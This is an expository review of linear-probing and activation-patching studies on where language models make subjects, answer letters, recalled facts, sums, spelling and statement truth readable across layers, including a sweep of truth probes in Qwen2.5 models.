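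*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) reports a sudden jump in probe accuracy between BERT's first two layers. Its probes read single tokens to identify a sentence's construction, the pattern in which a verb combines with its subject and objects. Accuracy was near the chance level of 25% at layer 1, above 90% at layer 2, and still above 90% at layer 12. Even the probe on the verb was near chance at layer 1, which is odd because verbs such as "give" favour particular constructions. Constructions are also grammatical labels, so the concept labels in Kavuri and colleagues' study, which could also be read in early layers, are closer to a question's subject.

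### Word identity in deeper layers

If the early result depends on the words in the question, each word's identity should be easy to read near the input. It is, and it usually becomes harder to read in later layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed each word's own vector in 25 models for the word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes for the lexeme in English text.

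| Model | Relative depth 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The decline is steep in BERT and DeBERTa, which read text in both directions, but much milder in the newer models that predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy even rises over the first quarter of the network. By contrast, accuracy for inflection in Llama-3-8B starts at 0.91 and stays between 0.96 and 0.98 at the other four depths.

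*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) had already suggested a similar order in BERT. It found that different regions of the network handle different steps of traditional language processing, from word classes and grammar to meaning. Li and Subramani's results only partly fit that picture, because inflection is a basic property of a word but remains readable through the final layer.

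Their control test is more informative about word counting than the lexeme scores are. They gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. For Llama-3-8B, the probe got 87% of the random labels right at layer 0 but only about 46% a quarter of the way up. These figures come from subtracting their selectivity score (real accuracy minus control accuracy) from the inflection accuracy. A linear probe at layer 0 can therefore give words almost any weights, as the word-counting argument requires, but a probe a quarter of the way up is much more limited.

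Li and Subramani describe lexeme information as becoming more non-linear with depth. However, their small neural-network probes scored only slightly higher than their linear probes at most depths, which means much of the drop in scores with depth occurs for both kinds of probe.

The subject does not have to fade too. Li and Subramani read the vector at the word itself, while a subject probe usually reads the last token. Once attention has copied evidence of anatomy to the last token, that evidence can stay there even if the vector at "artery" no longer identifies the word as clearly.

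Word counting also helps explain why probes can read the subject in early layers but read it most accurately in late ones. A word like "discharge" could come from a question about medicine, law or electricity. MMLU also separates high school biology from college biology, which share most of their vocabulary. Later layers can use context to settle some of these cases, which would add a few points to an accuracy that is already high.

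### Do simple labels always come first?

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed "concept depth", an influential version of the idea that simple labels come first. They trained linear probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, on nine two-class datasets, and concluded that models pick up simpler concepts in shallower layers. They sorted the datasets into three groups.

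| Behaviour of the probes | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Accurate in the shallow layers | Hate speech, common claims |
| Sudden rise in the intermediate layers | Facts about cities, film reviews, sentence sentiment, sarcasm |
| Later or weaker results | Altered facts, multi-step questions, tracking a flipped coin |

The overall trend is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Jin and colleagues counted a dataset as easy if probes did well on it in the early or middle layers, so easy datasets were bound to look shallow. They also measured difficulty separately, by how accurately Llama-3-8B answered the questions itself, and this measure matches the groups poorly. Llama was right on only 56% of the common claims, which the probes could read in shallow layers, but on 94% of the film reviews, where the probes improved suddenly in the intermediate layers.

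An early plateau is also ambiguous, because probe accuracy can level off early either when the first layers contain everything a linear probe can use or when no layer contains much. Jin and colleagues noticed that every model converged early on tasks where accuracy changed little with depth. For hate speech, the plateau was at about 0.8, which leaves a fair number of posts that the probes never classified correctly.

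In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens (2026) used labels closer to a question's subject. He probed four chat models for 16 task categories, using 215 prompts. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. Prompts that require logical reasoning may well use distinctive wording, which could explain why this category is readable early even though the concept isn't simple.

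The order of the categories is uncertain, because each has only about 13 prompts. Bouwens normally rescaled each coordinate before fitting the probes. When he used the raw activations instead, the new ranking of categories correlated with the original at only 0.287. When he scaled each prompt's vector to the same length, the correlation fell to 0.101. He therefore compares only the broad early, middle and late phases, which seems as much as the data can support.

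Some models appear to be exceptions even to the broad pattern. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, trained probes on the average token vector in three small versions of GPT-2 to tell apart sentiment, addition and factual questions. In standard GPT-2, accuracy rose steadily with depth. In GPT-2-medium, it climbed sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers. They report that DistilGPT-2 peaked in the middle, around layers 5 and 6, but it has only six layers, so this would also be a late peak.

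This result is surprising because addition problems and film reviews use such different words that a probe on averaged embeddings should separate them almost perfectly at layer 0. The most likely explanation is that the prompt set was too small for the probes to learn which directions matter. The reported scores are also inconsistent, with GPT-2-medium averaging 73% at the final layer in one experiment and nearly 90% in another. The result does show that a probe's accuracy on a task label can keep improving to the end of a network, but there is stronger evidence for that in three of Kavuri and colleagues' models, where concept probes peaked at the last layer.

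### Labels that need more than word counts

Word counting fails most clearly on the answer letter. In the inequality question from Eedi, the correct option is B, 10 ≤ n. Swapping the contents of options B and C changes the correct letter to C but leaves every word count unchanged. A classifier that only counts words must give both versions the same prediction, so it gets at least one of them wrong. To read the letter, a probe needs layers where the model has linked each option's content to its position and computed which content is right.

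For other labels, researchers can test how well the words alone predict the label by training a classifier directly on the text. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, did this for Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions into six levels of difficulty, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They used 1,128 questions, 188 at each level. Verbs are strong clues to the level, since "define" suggests remembering and "design" suggests creating. A classifier trained on word frequencies was right 73% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Linear probes on the last token reached 90% at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, layer 4 in two models with the Llama architecture, and layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B. Accuracy stayed roughly constant in later layers.

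Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that the probes find more than surface wording. They may be right, but the 17-point gap doesn't settle it. The word-frequency classifier has to learn the weight of every word from about 940 training questions, and it knows nothing about a verb it hasn't seen. A probe can use the fact that "devise" has an embedding similar to that of "design". A better baseline would be a probe on the averaged embeddings at layer 0, which has this knowledge of words but no access to their order. (They did test a classifier on sentence embeddings from a separate model, which scored 62%.)

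In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) ran the most useful experiment on this question, because it changes how much the words reveal while keeping the label the same. The label is whether someone who shares a finished project wants recognition or criticism. The messages in each pair differ only in their opening and end with identical text about a project, such as a birdhouse. The sender mentions being proud in one opening and asks for blunt feedback in the other. Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and tested the probe on wording it hadn't seen in training. A word-count classifier scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

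In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon let the wording of the openings give away the label, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer tested, including layer 6. A perfect score in an early layer may be due more to the dataset's wording than to the model.

The score of 0.74 at layer 6 could come from related vocabulary, without the model having begun to infer intent. "Flaws" and "mistakes" have related embeddings, so a probe trained on one may respond to the other even though a word-count classifier can't. With only eight pairs of openings, the exact scores also depend heavily on the phrases Kwon chose. The rise from layer 6 to layer 24 is harder to explain by vocabulary alone.

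*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that a classifier using word statistics did significantly worse than an activation probe. Both were trained on artificial conversations and tested on other datasets, where the vocabulary could differ. Part of the probe's advantage may come from transferring better to new vocabulary and from learning which tokens to weight most, which a plain linear probe does not do.

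### Does the model use the subject where a probe can read it?

A probe that finds the subject at layer 3 doesn't show that layer 3 uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations partway through a run and measure the effect on later computation.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had language models play research partners at four levels of expertise and probed one model for the partner's expertise as it processed the conversations. Probe accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the middle of the network. An attribute stated outright in the prompt stayed readable throughout.

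Okamoto and Sarti then took the difference in activations between levels of expertise and added it at various layers. Adding it at the layer where expertise was most readable barely changed a measurement taken at a fixed late layer. Adding it past the midpoint had more than ten times the effect, with almost the whole change reaching the late layer. A comparison with random changes and a second method without probes both supported the result. They conclude that the model represents expertise well before it acts on it. They present the study, which used one model and artificial conversations, as a first demonstration.

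The early effect may also be weak because a change at an early layer passes through many more layers before it is measured, and those layers may undo it. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports this kind of recovery. Adding a probe's direction at a single layer, chosen from those where probe accuracy was near its highest, had an immediate effect that disappeared within a few layers. Adding it across a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. If a researcher intervenes at only one token, later attention can also copy the same evidence back in from the original words at other positions. A failed early intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information there.

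Kwon's results also suggest that a probe can read information some layers before the model uses it. Qwen2.5-3B respected people's wish for recognition rather than feedback only 65% of the time, even though a probe could read that wish perfectly at layer 24. Adding a direction at layer 30 raised this to 98%. An earlier attempt at layer 24 had failed, but it also calculated the direction differently, and Kwon didn't test the layer and the method separately. In two other models, the intervention worked best 57% and 59% of the way through the network.

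By contrast, when Raimondi and Gabbrielli pushed activations towards the "create" level at layers 5 and 10, the text shifted towards analysis and stayed readable. The same push at layers 15 and 20 produced repetitive nonsense. They tested only one model and judged the text from examples, so the result shows little more than that early changes can sometimes affect the output.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) gives clearer evidence that early information can affect the answer. It used pairs of prompts with small differences, and replaced selected activations from one prompt with those from the other. In Llama models, replacements before a certain layer changed the answer, while replacements after it mostly had no effect. This seems to be the reverse of Okamoto and Sarti's result, but the two are compatible if the replaced tokens hold information that attention copies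 in later layers, because a replacement must come before the copying to change what is copied. The same reasoning suggests that the activations at the word "artery" could have a large effect on the answer at layer 3, even if nothing yet uses the copy of "anatomy" that a probe finds at the last token.

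## How the answer is worked out and when it becomes readable

A probe can read a question's subject early because each word adds its own evidence about the subject. Evidence for the right answer rarely builds up word by word. For example, the word "Paris" alone is no evidence that Paris is the right answer, because that depends on which country the question names.

### Why counting words can't find the answer

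Two questions, "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Italy?", and two proposed answers, Paris and Rome, combine into four prompts, each with one question and one proposed answer.

| | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | right | wrong |
| Capital of Italy | wrong | right |

Let f, i, p and r be the weights that a word-counting classifier gives to "France", "Italy", "Paris" and "Rome", and let b cover everything the four prompts share. If a positive score means "right", the two right pairs require

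b + f + p > 0 and b + i + r > 0

and the two wrong pairs require

b + f + r < 0 and b + i + p < 0

The conditions for the right pairs add up to 2b + f + i + p + r > 0, and those for the wrong pairs add up to 2b + f + i + p + r < 0. No set of weights can satisfy both.

This pattern, which logicians call exclusive-or, also appeared in the earlier example with the coordinates a and b. The label depends only on whether two yes-or-no facts differ: whether the question names Italy and whether the proposed answer is Rome. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four prompts right. A probe on the averaged embeddings at layer 0 has the same limit, because it too counts words. Adding more countries doesn't help, because if every country appears with every capital equally often, the right and wrong pairs have the same average score whatever the weights.

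A feedforward block can compute whether the proposed answer is right once attention has copied information about both words to the same token. Let F be 1 if the question names France and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 if the proposed answer is Paris and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes max(0, F + P − 1) outputs 1 for France with Paris and 0 for the other three prompts. A second unit can do the same for Italy and Rome. The sum of their outputs is 1 for right pairs and 0 for wrong ones, so a linear probe after this layer can read correctness from a single direction.

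These two units contain the facts, since nothing in the prompt links Paris to France. The model therefore has to gather the words in one place and look up a fact before a linear probe can read correctness, and both steps take layers. With real questions, the words alone sometimes help predict correctness. For example, if "all of the above" is right more often than other options, a classifier that only counts words gains a few points of accuracy.

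### A multiple-choice question, step by step

With a multiple-choice question, the model also has to turn its answer into a letter. It reads the question, recalls the fact, scores each option, chooses one, finds that option's letter and carries the letter to the last token.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses linear probes to trace the later steps in two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). The researchers trained the probes on ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions. They also tested the probes on questions that require no recall because they state their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" Every prompt lists four options on separate lines and ends with "Answer: (".

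The option scores appear at the line break after each option. A probe there, trained to tell right options from wrong ones, was weak in the early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed strong through the last. Without retraining, it ranked the options perfectly on the color questions from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen. The score for B can't come from a comparison with C and D, because the model has not yet processed those options when it reaches the line break after B.

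The researchers used a second probe, with four classes, to look for the overall winner after the last option. In an ordinary prompt, the winner's letter always matches its place in the list, because the options are lettered in order. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters and left the options where they were, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. They then tested the existing probes against both the winner's letter and its place in the list.

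| What becomes readable | Where in the prompt | In which layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an option is right | Line break after that option | Middle layers to the end |
| The winner's place in the list | Line break after the last option | Middle layers |
| The winner's letter | "Answer: (" | Late layers |

At the end of the list, the probe could identify the winning option's place but failed on its shuffled letter at every layer. At "Answer: (", the probe's accuracy on the letter rose in the late layers to nearly 100%. The place in the list is a pointer that the model can use to find the letter. It is not quite the answer content, since knowing that the answer is the first option doesn't reveal that the option is "white".

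In the later layers, the winner also became harder to read at the end of the list. The paper suggests that attention has by then copied the information to the answer position, so the model no longer needs it at the earlier position. If so, layer sweeps at the end of the list and at the last token would find different peak layers for the same decision.

### When the letter reaches the last token

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to test whether the model uses these signals. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) applied it to multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*.

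1. Take two versions of a question that the model answers correctly, with the right option under A in one and under B in the other.
2. Run the B version and save the last token's vector at every layer.
3. Run the A version, but at one layer replace the last token's vector with the saved one.
4. Check whether the model now favors A or B, and repeat for every layer.

In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, patching before about layer 22 had almost no effect, because the later layers could still read the options in the A version and write "A" into the last token's vector. Patching at layer 24 or later switched the model's answer to B. The letter therefore reaches the last token at a relative depth of about 0.75. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced most of this effect to a single attention head in layer 24.

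The letter did not become the model's top prediction immediately, according to the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to an intermediate vector as if no layers remained. The correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Attention produced the differences between the letters' scores, while the feedforward blocks raised all four scores together.

Olmo needed more layers to settle on the right letter when the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X. It first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letter only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the patch changed A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4 without moving the right option. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may supply the option's place in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that place. Their suggestion fits the shuffled-letter results well, although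 the two come from different models.

Finding the letter is also a separate skill from knowing the answer. During Olmo's training, its accuracy on an easy color-copying task with lettered options jumped from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, but some checkpoints from that period still did poorly on harder questions. Low accuracy from a letter probe in a small model may therefore mean that the model can't use the lettered format, even if it knows the fact.

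*When Models Decide and When They Bind* uses a narrower form of patching, which replaces only the part of a vector that the probe reads. It measures the result as

(score after patching − score before) / (score in the other run − score before)

where the score is the model's raw score for the other run's letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully transferred the other run's preference. For the four-class probe, the value was near 0 at the end of the list and at the word "Answer", then rose sharply at the final bracket. A probe can thus read the winner at the end of the list, but changing what it reads there barely affects the output.

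Changing the scores of individual options had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave each option the correctness score of the same-lettered option in the other run, the value was 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen. Matching the options by content instead had no useful effect, as expected, because the right option still receives a right option's score. A plausible explanation for both results is that attention near the end of the prompt goes back to the separate options rather than relying on the summary after the last one.

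### Recalling a fact without options

An open question doesn't come with a list of possible answers, so the model has to find the answer in its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this process in two older models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only those where the model gave the right next token ("Apple").

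The process starts at the last token of the entity's name, here "Music". Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector at the last token of each entity's name and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of top tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the entity rose with depth to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feedforward blocks at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%. The early feedforward blocks therefore seem to add most of what the model retrieves about the entity.

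The information then has to reach the last token. To find out when it does, Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to certain words over a short range of layers. Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the entity's name lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the entity, and attention uses it as a kind of query to extract the right property of the entity.

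For 68% of the prompts, the answer was the top token in the attention output at the last token in at least one layer, compared with 31% for the output of feedforward blocks. The extraction is more than copying, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's vector just before attention moved it to the top. These ranks are approximate, since the unembedding is designed for the last layer and may decode earlier ones inaccurately.

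In "Beats Music is owned by", the model processes "Music" before "is owned by". A probe that finds "Apple" at "Music" has therefore found one of several stored properties of the company, before the model has processed the words that specify which property is needed.

### How one vector can hold many answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a small transformer can store facts in this way. In their construction, every possible answer has its own code, a list of +1s and −1s. An entity's vector is a stack of these codes, one for each relation:

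x = (v₁, v₂, ..., v_R)

For Marie Curie, v₁ might be the code for Warsaw, her birthplace, and v₂ the code for physicist, her occupation. A linear probe for birthplaces only has to read the first block of numbers. For N entities and R relations, the vector needs 6R log₂ N + 1 numbers, so 4,096 entities with eight relations each would need 577.

To answer a question about relation j, the network has to keep block j and remove the others. It computes a penalty f for each block, which is 0 for block j and at least 2 for every other block. It then calculates

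max(0, v − f) − max(0, −v − f)

for each number v in the block. If f is 0, the result is v. If f is 2 or more, the result is 0, because v is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1. Only the requested answer survives.

In this construction, a linear probe can read the answer from the entity's vector when the relation is fixed. The same answer can be nonlinear when the relation varies from prompt to prompt, because it then depends on the combination of entity and relation, just as correctness depended on the combination of country and capital.

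Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for linearly readable properties in five real language models. For each relation and layer, they trained a separate probe on vectors from the entity's tokens to predict the output embedding of the answer's first token. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by comparing its embedding with the prediction. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct token's rank, so a correct token in second place counts as 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

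| Type of entity | Score at layer 0 | Best score | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.70 | 28 |
| Companies | 0.36 | 0.58 | 24 |
| Buildings | 0.31 | 0.55 | 32 |
| Films | 0.26 | 0.46 | 28 |
| Programming languages | 0.47 | 0.55 | 8 |

Probes at layer 0 already do fairly well, probably in part because names give clues. A first name can suggest someone's gender, language and country of birth without any stored knowledge of the person. Probes at later layers do much better for people and buildings, but only slightly better for programming languages.

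Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50% to 80% of the network's depth. That range describes the average curve reasonably well, but not the individual results, which range from layer 8 of 32 to the last layer. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the last layer was best for all five types of entity. A second test used facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and left out, for each model, any it had not learned, which makes the test better evidence for when recall happens. The combined score peaked at about 75% of the depth in all three models tested.

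### Carries, sums and digits

Addition problems show calculation more clearly than recalled facts do, because their answers may not have been in the model's training data. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, probed the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 347 + 285 = " in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This model has 32 layers and correctly answered 97% of additions with numbers of up to six digits.

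| Label | Layer where it is reliably readable | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the expression | About 14 | 0.44 |
| Whether a column produces a carry | About 19 | 0.59 |
| The sum, among ten neighboring values | About 19 | 0.59 |
| Each separate digit of the sum | About 25 to 28 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Right answer ranked first by the logit lens | 23 to 31, most often 30 | 0.72 to 0.97 |

The form of the expression, meaning whether the larger number comes first, the smaller comes first, or the two are equal, is a kind of input metadata. Yan trained a probe for it on two-digit numbers, and by layer 14 the probe reached nearly 100% accuracy on four-digit ones. This is late for input metadata, probably because the model has to compare the two numbers. Swapping the numbers changes the label but not the word counts.

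It is harder to explain why the probes for carries only started to improve around layer 14. Llama 3 treats a three-digit number as a single token, so a word count can give each number a weight equal to its units digit. The total then reaches 10 exactly when the units column produces a carry, which makes carries linear in the input, at least in principle. Perhaps attention doesn't bring the two numbers to the last token in a usable form before layer 14. The units digit of the sum is not linear in the input, because it determines whether the sum is odd. A sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd, which is exclusive-or again.

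Yan describes the separate digits as a later stage, in which the model splits a completed sum into its parts. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The probe for the sum distinguished ten neighboring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their units digit. The units digit is therefore already readable at layer 19 when the sum falls in a known, narrow range. The digit probes had to work for all three-digit sums, and their dataset had 1,000 problems, compared with 4,000 for each narrow range. The later layers may hold the digits in a more general form, but the smaller dataset could also explain part of the delay.

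It is still plausible that the model works out the carries before the output. The logit lens supports this order, since the right answer never ranked first before layer 23. But Yan used no interventions, so the results don't show that the model calculates the sum from the carries that the probes detect.

### The same fact as a stored property and as an answer

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for a word's last letter, separately as a property of the word and as the answer to a question. They first placed each word in a statement, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and probed the word's own tokens. They then asked for the last letter and probed the final token of the question.

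Probe accuracy is measured against a floor, which is the best score a simple predictor can get from facts such as the word's length or which letters it contains. At the word itself, the probe for the last letter beat this floor by 0.31 on average, and about 73% of that margin was already present at layer 0. The model's first representation of a word therefore contains much of the information about its last letter, even without a question.

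When the model was asked the question, accuracy at the final token followed a different curve. It rose briefly at about 10% of the depth, by a similar amount in small and large models, then rose again in the second half of the network, by much more in the larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, accuracy was 0.26 above the floor at the final token and 0.31 above it at the word itself. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the final token had the larger margin, 0.43 compared with 0.34 at the word.

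The late rise depended mostly on the specific question asked. Asking about a different property of the same word, such as its length, produced about 8% of the total effect on the last-letter probe, while about 70% required asking for the last letter itself. Acharya and colleagues can't tell whether the late layers recompute the letter, combine information from several tokens or just put existing information into a form a linear probe can read more easily.

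The results were different for word length. At the word's last token, the probe did no better than the floor (+0.003). At the end of a question about length, with three solved examples in the prompt, it beat the floor by 0.38. The model seems to work out the length only when asked, or at least doesn't store it in a linear form at the word.

Some of the probes' accuracy at layer 0 may come from memorized tokens. The researchers tested the probes on words not in the training data, but a new word can end in a familiar token. A probe that has learned that the token "ing" goes with the letter g will be right about many unseen words without using any general information about spelling.

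These results make it risky to name a single layer where a fact becomes readable. Probes can read a word's last letter at the word itself in layer 0, then at the question's final token in an early layer, and then more clearly at that token in the late layers of a large model. If a sweep across layers reports only its highest score, that score could come from either of the two rises at the final token, which have different causes.

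### Models that reason in text

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They work out the answer over thousands of tokens as well as through the layers, so where a probe can read it depends on both the token position and the layer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1, a 61-layer reasoning model, as it worked through multiple-choice questions. They trained the probes to predict the letter the model eventually gave, whether or not it was right. An ordinary linear probe on a single token reached only 32% accuracy at its best layer, barely better than chance. The letter was evidently not readable in the same form at every point in the text.

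An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines their vectors and classifies the result, worked much better. It averaged 88% accuracy on questions from a corrected version of MMLU at layer 32, its best layer. Accuracy rose sharply at about layer 20, a relative depth of 0.33, and the answer stayed readable until about layer 60. A control probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the attention probe was not simply solving the questions itself.

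Layer 20 is not directly comparable with the depths found by last-token readout, because the attention probe can use a strong signal from any earlier token, while a last-token probe can use that signal only after the model's own attention has moved it to the last token. The attention probe is also harder to train because its fitting problem is not convex. In a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model, the probes failed at most layers but succeeded at others. Boppana and colleagues suspect that unstable training caused the failures, which a reader of the layer sweep could easily mistake for a pattern in the model.

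On the corrected MMLU, the probe was already accurate when the reasoning began, while a second language model that was given only the written reasoning couldn't predict the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer was readable in the same layers, but the probe's accuracy rose gradually over the course of the reasoning, at a similar rate to the second model's. The harder questions therefore affected when the answer became readable more than which layers it was readable in. The answer also became readable later in a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters, where the probe started near chance even on the easier questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

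In one example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model began writing about the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

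## How deep the best layer lies for truth and correctness

Most of the probes in the previous section were built to identify a particular answer, such as a letter, a digit or a company's name. Other probes predict whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. They could flag false statements or unreliable replies while a model is running, but the builder must first choose which layer to read.

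### Three labels that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone asks Mistral 7B, a small open model, when the writer A. A. Milne was born, and it answers 1892 instead of the correct 1882. Researchers could train a probe to predict any of three labels.

| Label | What the model has processed when the probe reads it | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | A statement supplied by the researchers, such as "A. A. Milne was born in 1882" | True |
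| Correctness of the model's answer | The question and the model's own answer, 1892 | Wrong |
| Success of a forthcoming answer | Only the question | Will be wrong |

Correctness and forthcoming success have the same value for any given answer and differ only in when the probe reads the model. Truth differs from both because a model can encode the right fact while processing a false statement, but may not encode the right answer when its own answer is wrong. A correctness probe may then have only signs of uncertainty to use, and these can be misleading. The Milne question comes from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), where the model's answer to it was among the wrong answers that the probe rated most likely to be right.

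### Minimal pairs

Wu and Wei (2026) ran the most detailed layer sweep for truth in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They generated more than a million short statements from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, and arranged them in minimal pairs, which differ only in the words that determine whether each statement is true. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" is false.

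This arrangement prevents a probe from relying on the surrounding words. The true statement contains "Army" where the false one contains "Marine Corps", and the rest of the words are the same. In a word-counting classifier, those shared words add the same amount to both scores, so they can't help separate true statements from false ones.

The classifier could still learn that some endings are usually right. To prevent this, Wu and Wei took each false ending from another subject for whom it is true. For example, someone else in the data did serve in the Marine Corps, so that phrase also appears in true statements. The design resembles the earlier table of France, Italy, Paris and Rome, although real facts don't balance as exactly.

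The statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplaces, record labels and political parties. Wu and Wei tested the probes on relations absent from the training data, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning facts about one kind of relation. They also dropped facts where the subject and the answer share a word.

Some statements in the test set still contained clues to whether they were true. One true statement is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", which a reader could guess from the spelling. A classifier that read only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on a second relation, "is a subclass of". Wu and Wei kept both relations in the test set.

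Many public datasets have far bigger leaks. Wu and Wei trained word-count classifiers on 14 public safety datasets, with labels such as toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and got AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. As in Kwon's experiment, such leaks can make a difficult label seem readable in early layers.

### The best layer in seven sizes of Qwen2.5

Wu and Wei swept every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. They trained each linear probe on 100,000 labelled statements and read the last token of the prompt, a line break that follows every statement. They report the probe error, defined as

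probe error = 1 − AUROC

so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end | Reduction in error compared with the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
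| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

The best layer was 64% to 80% of the way through the network at every model size, and the error rose again in later layers. The next section discusses possible causes of this rise.

In the first layer, the probe error was 0.40 to 0.48, only slightly better than guessing. The word-counting argument predicts this, since the words alone reveal very little about truth in minimal pairs. The small advantage may come partly from the spelling clues.

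The cost of using the last layer instead of the best one appears to shrink in larger models, from about 0.085 to 0.018. Most of this is because the larger models have less error to remove. Wu and Wei's main finding is that probe error follows a power law in model size,

E = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. For the last-token probe with 100,000 labels, α was 0.27. The largest model has about 148 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its error should be lower by a factor of about 148^0.27, or 3.9. The gain from choosing the best layer fell by a factor of 4.7 over the same range. Relative to the remaining error, the choice of layer therefore matters almost as much in the 72B model as in the 0.5B one.

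The consistency across seven sizes is good evidence about Qwen2.5, but the sweep covers only one task and one model family. The range of 64% to 80% may not apply to other models, or to other labels in the same models.

### Other tokens, larger probes and more layers

In three of the Qwen2.5 models, Wu and Wei also compared probes that read only the last token with probes that read a learned weighted average of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last-token probes had 0.028 to 0.065 lower error, presumably because there was too little data to learn good weights. With 10,000 labels, the weighted-average probes had 0.025 to 0.046 lower error, so earlier tokens evidently hold some information about truth that a last-token probe doesn't pick up. In the 32B model, however, this advantage shrank to 0.008 with a million labels.

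Wu and Wei found that replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of up to 256 hidden units, reading the same layer, did not help. Across 13 models and with a million labels, the average AUROC always fell, by at most 0.004. At the layers they chose, a linear probe seems to find nearly everything a small network can. The test doesn't show whether this holds in the last layer, where a larger probe might recover some of what a linear one misses.

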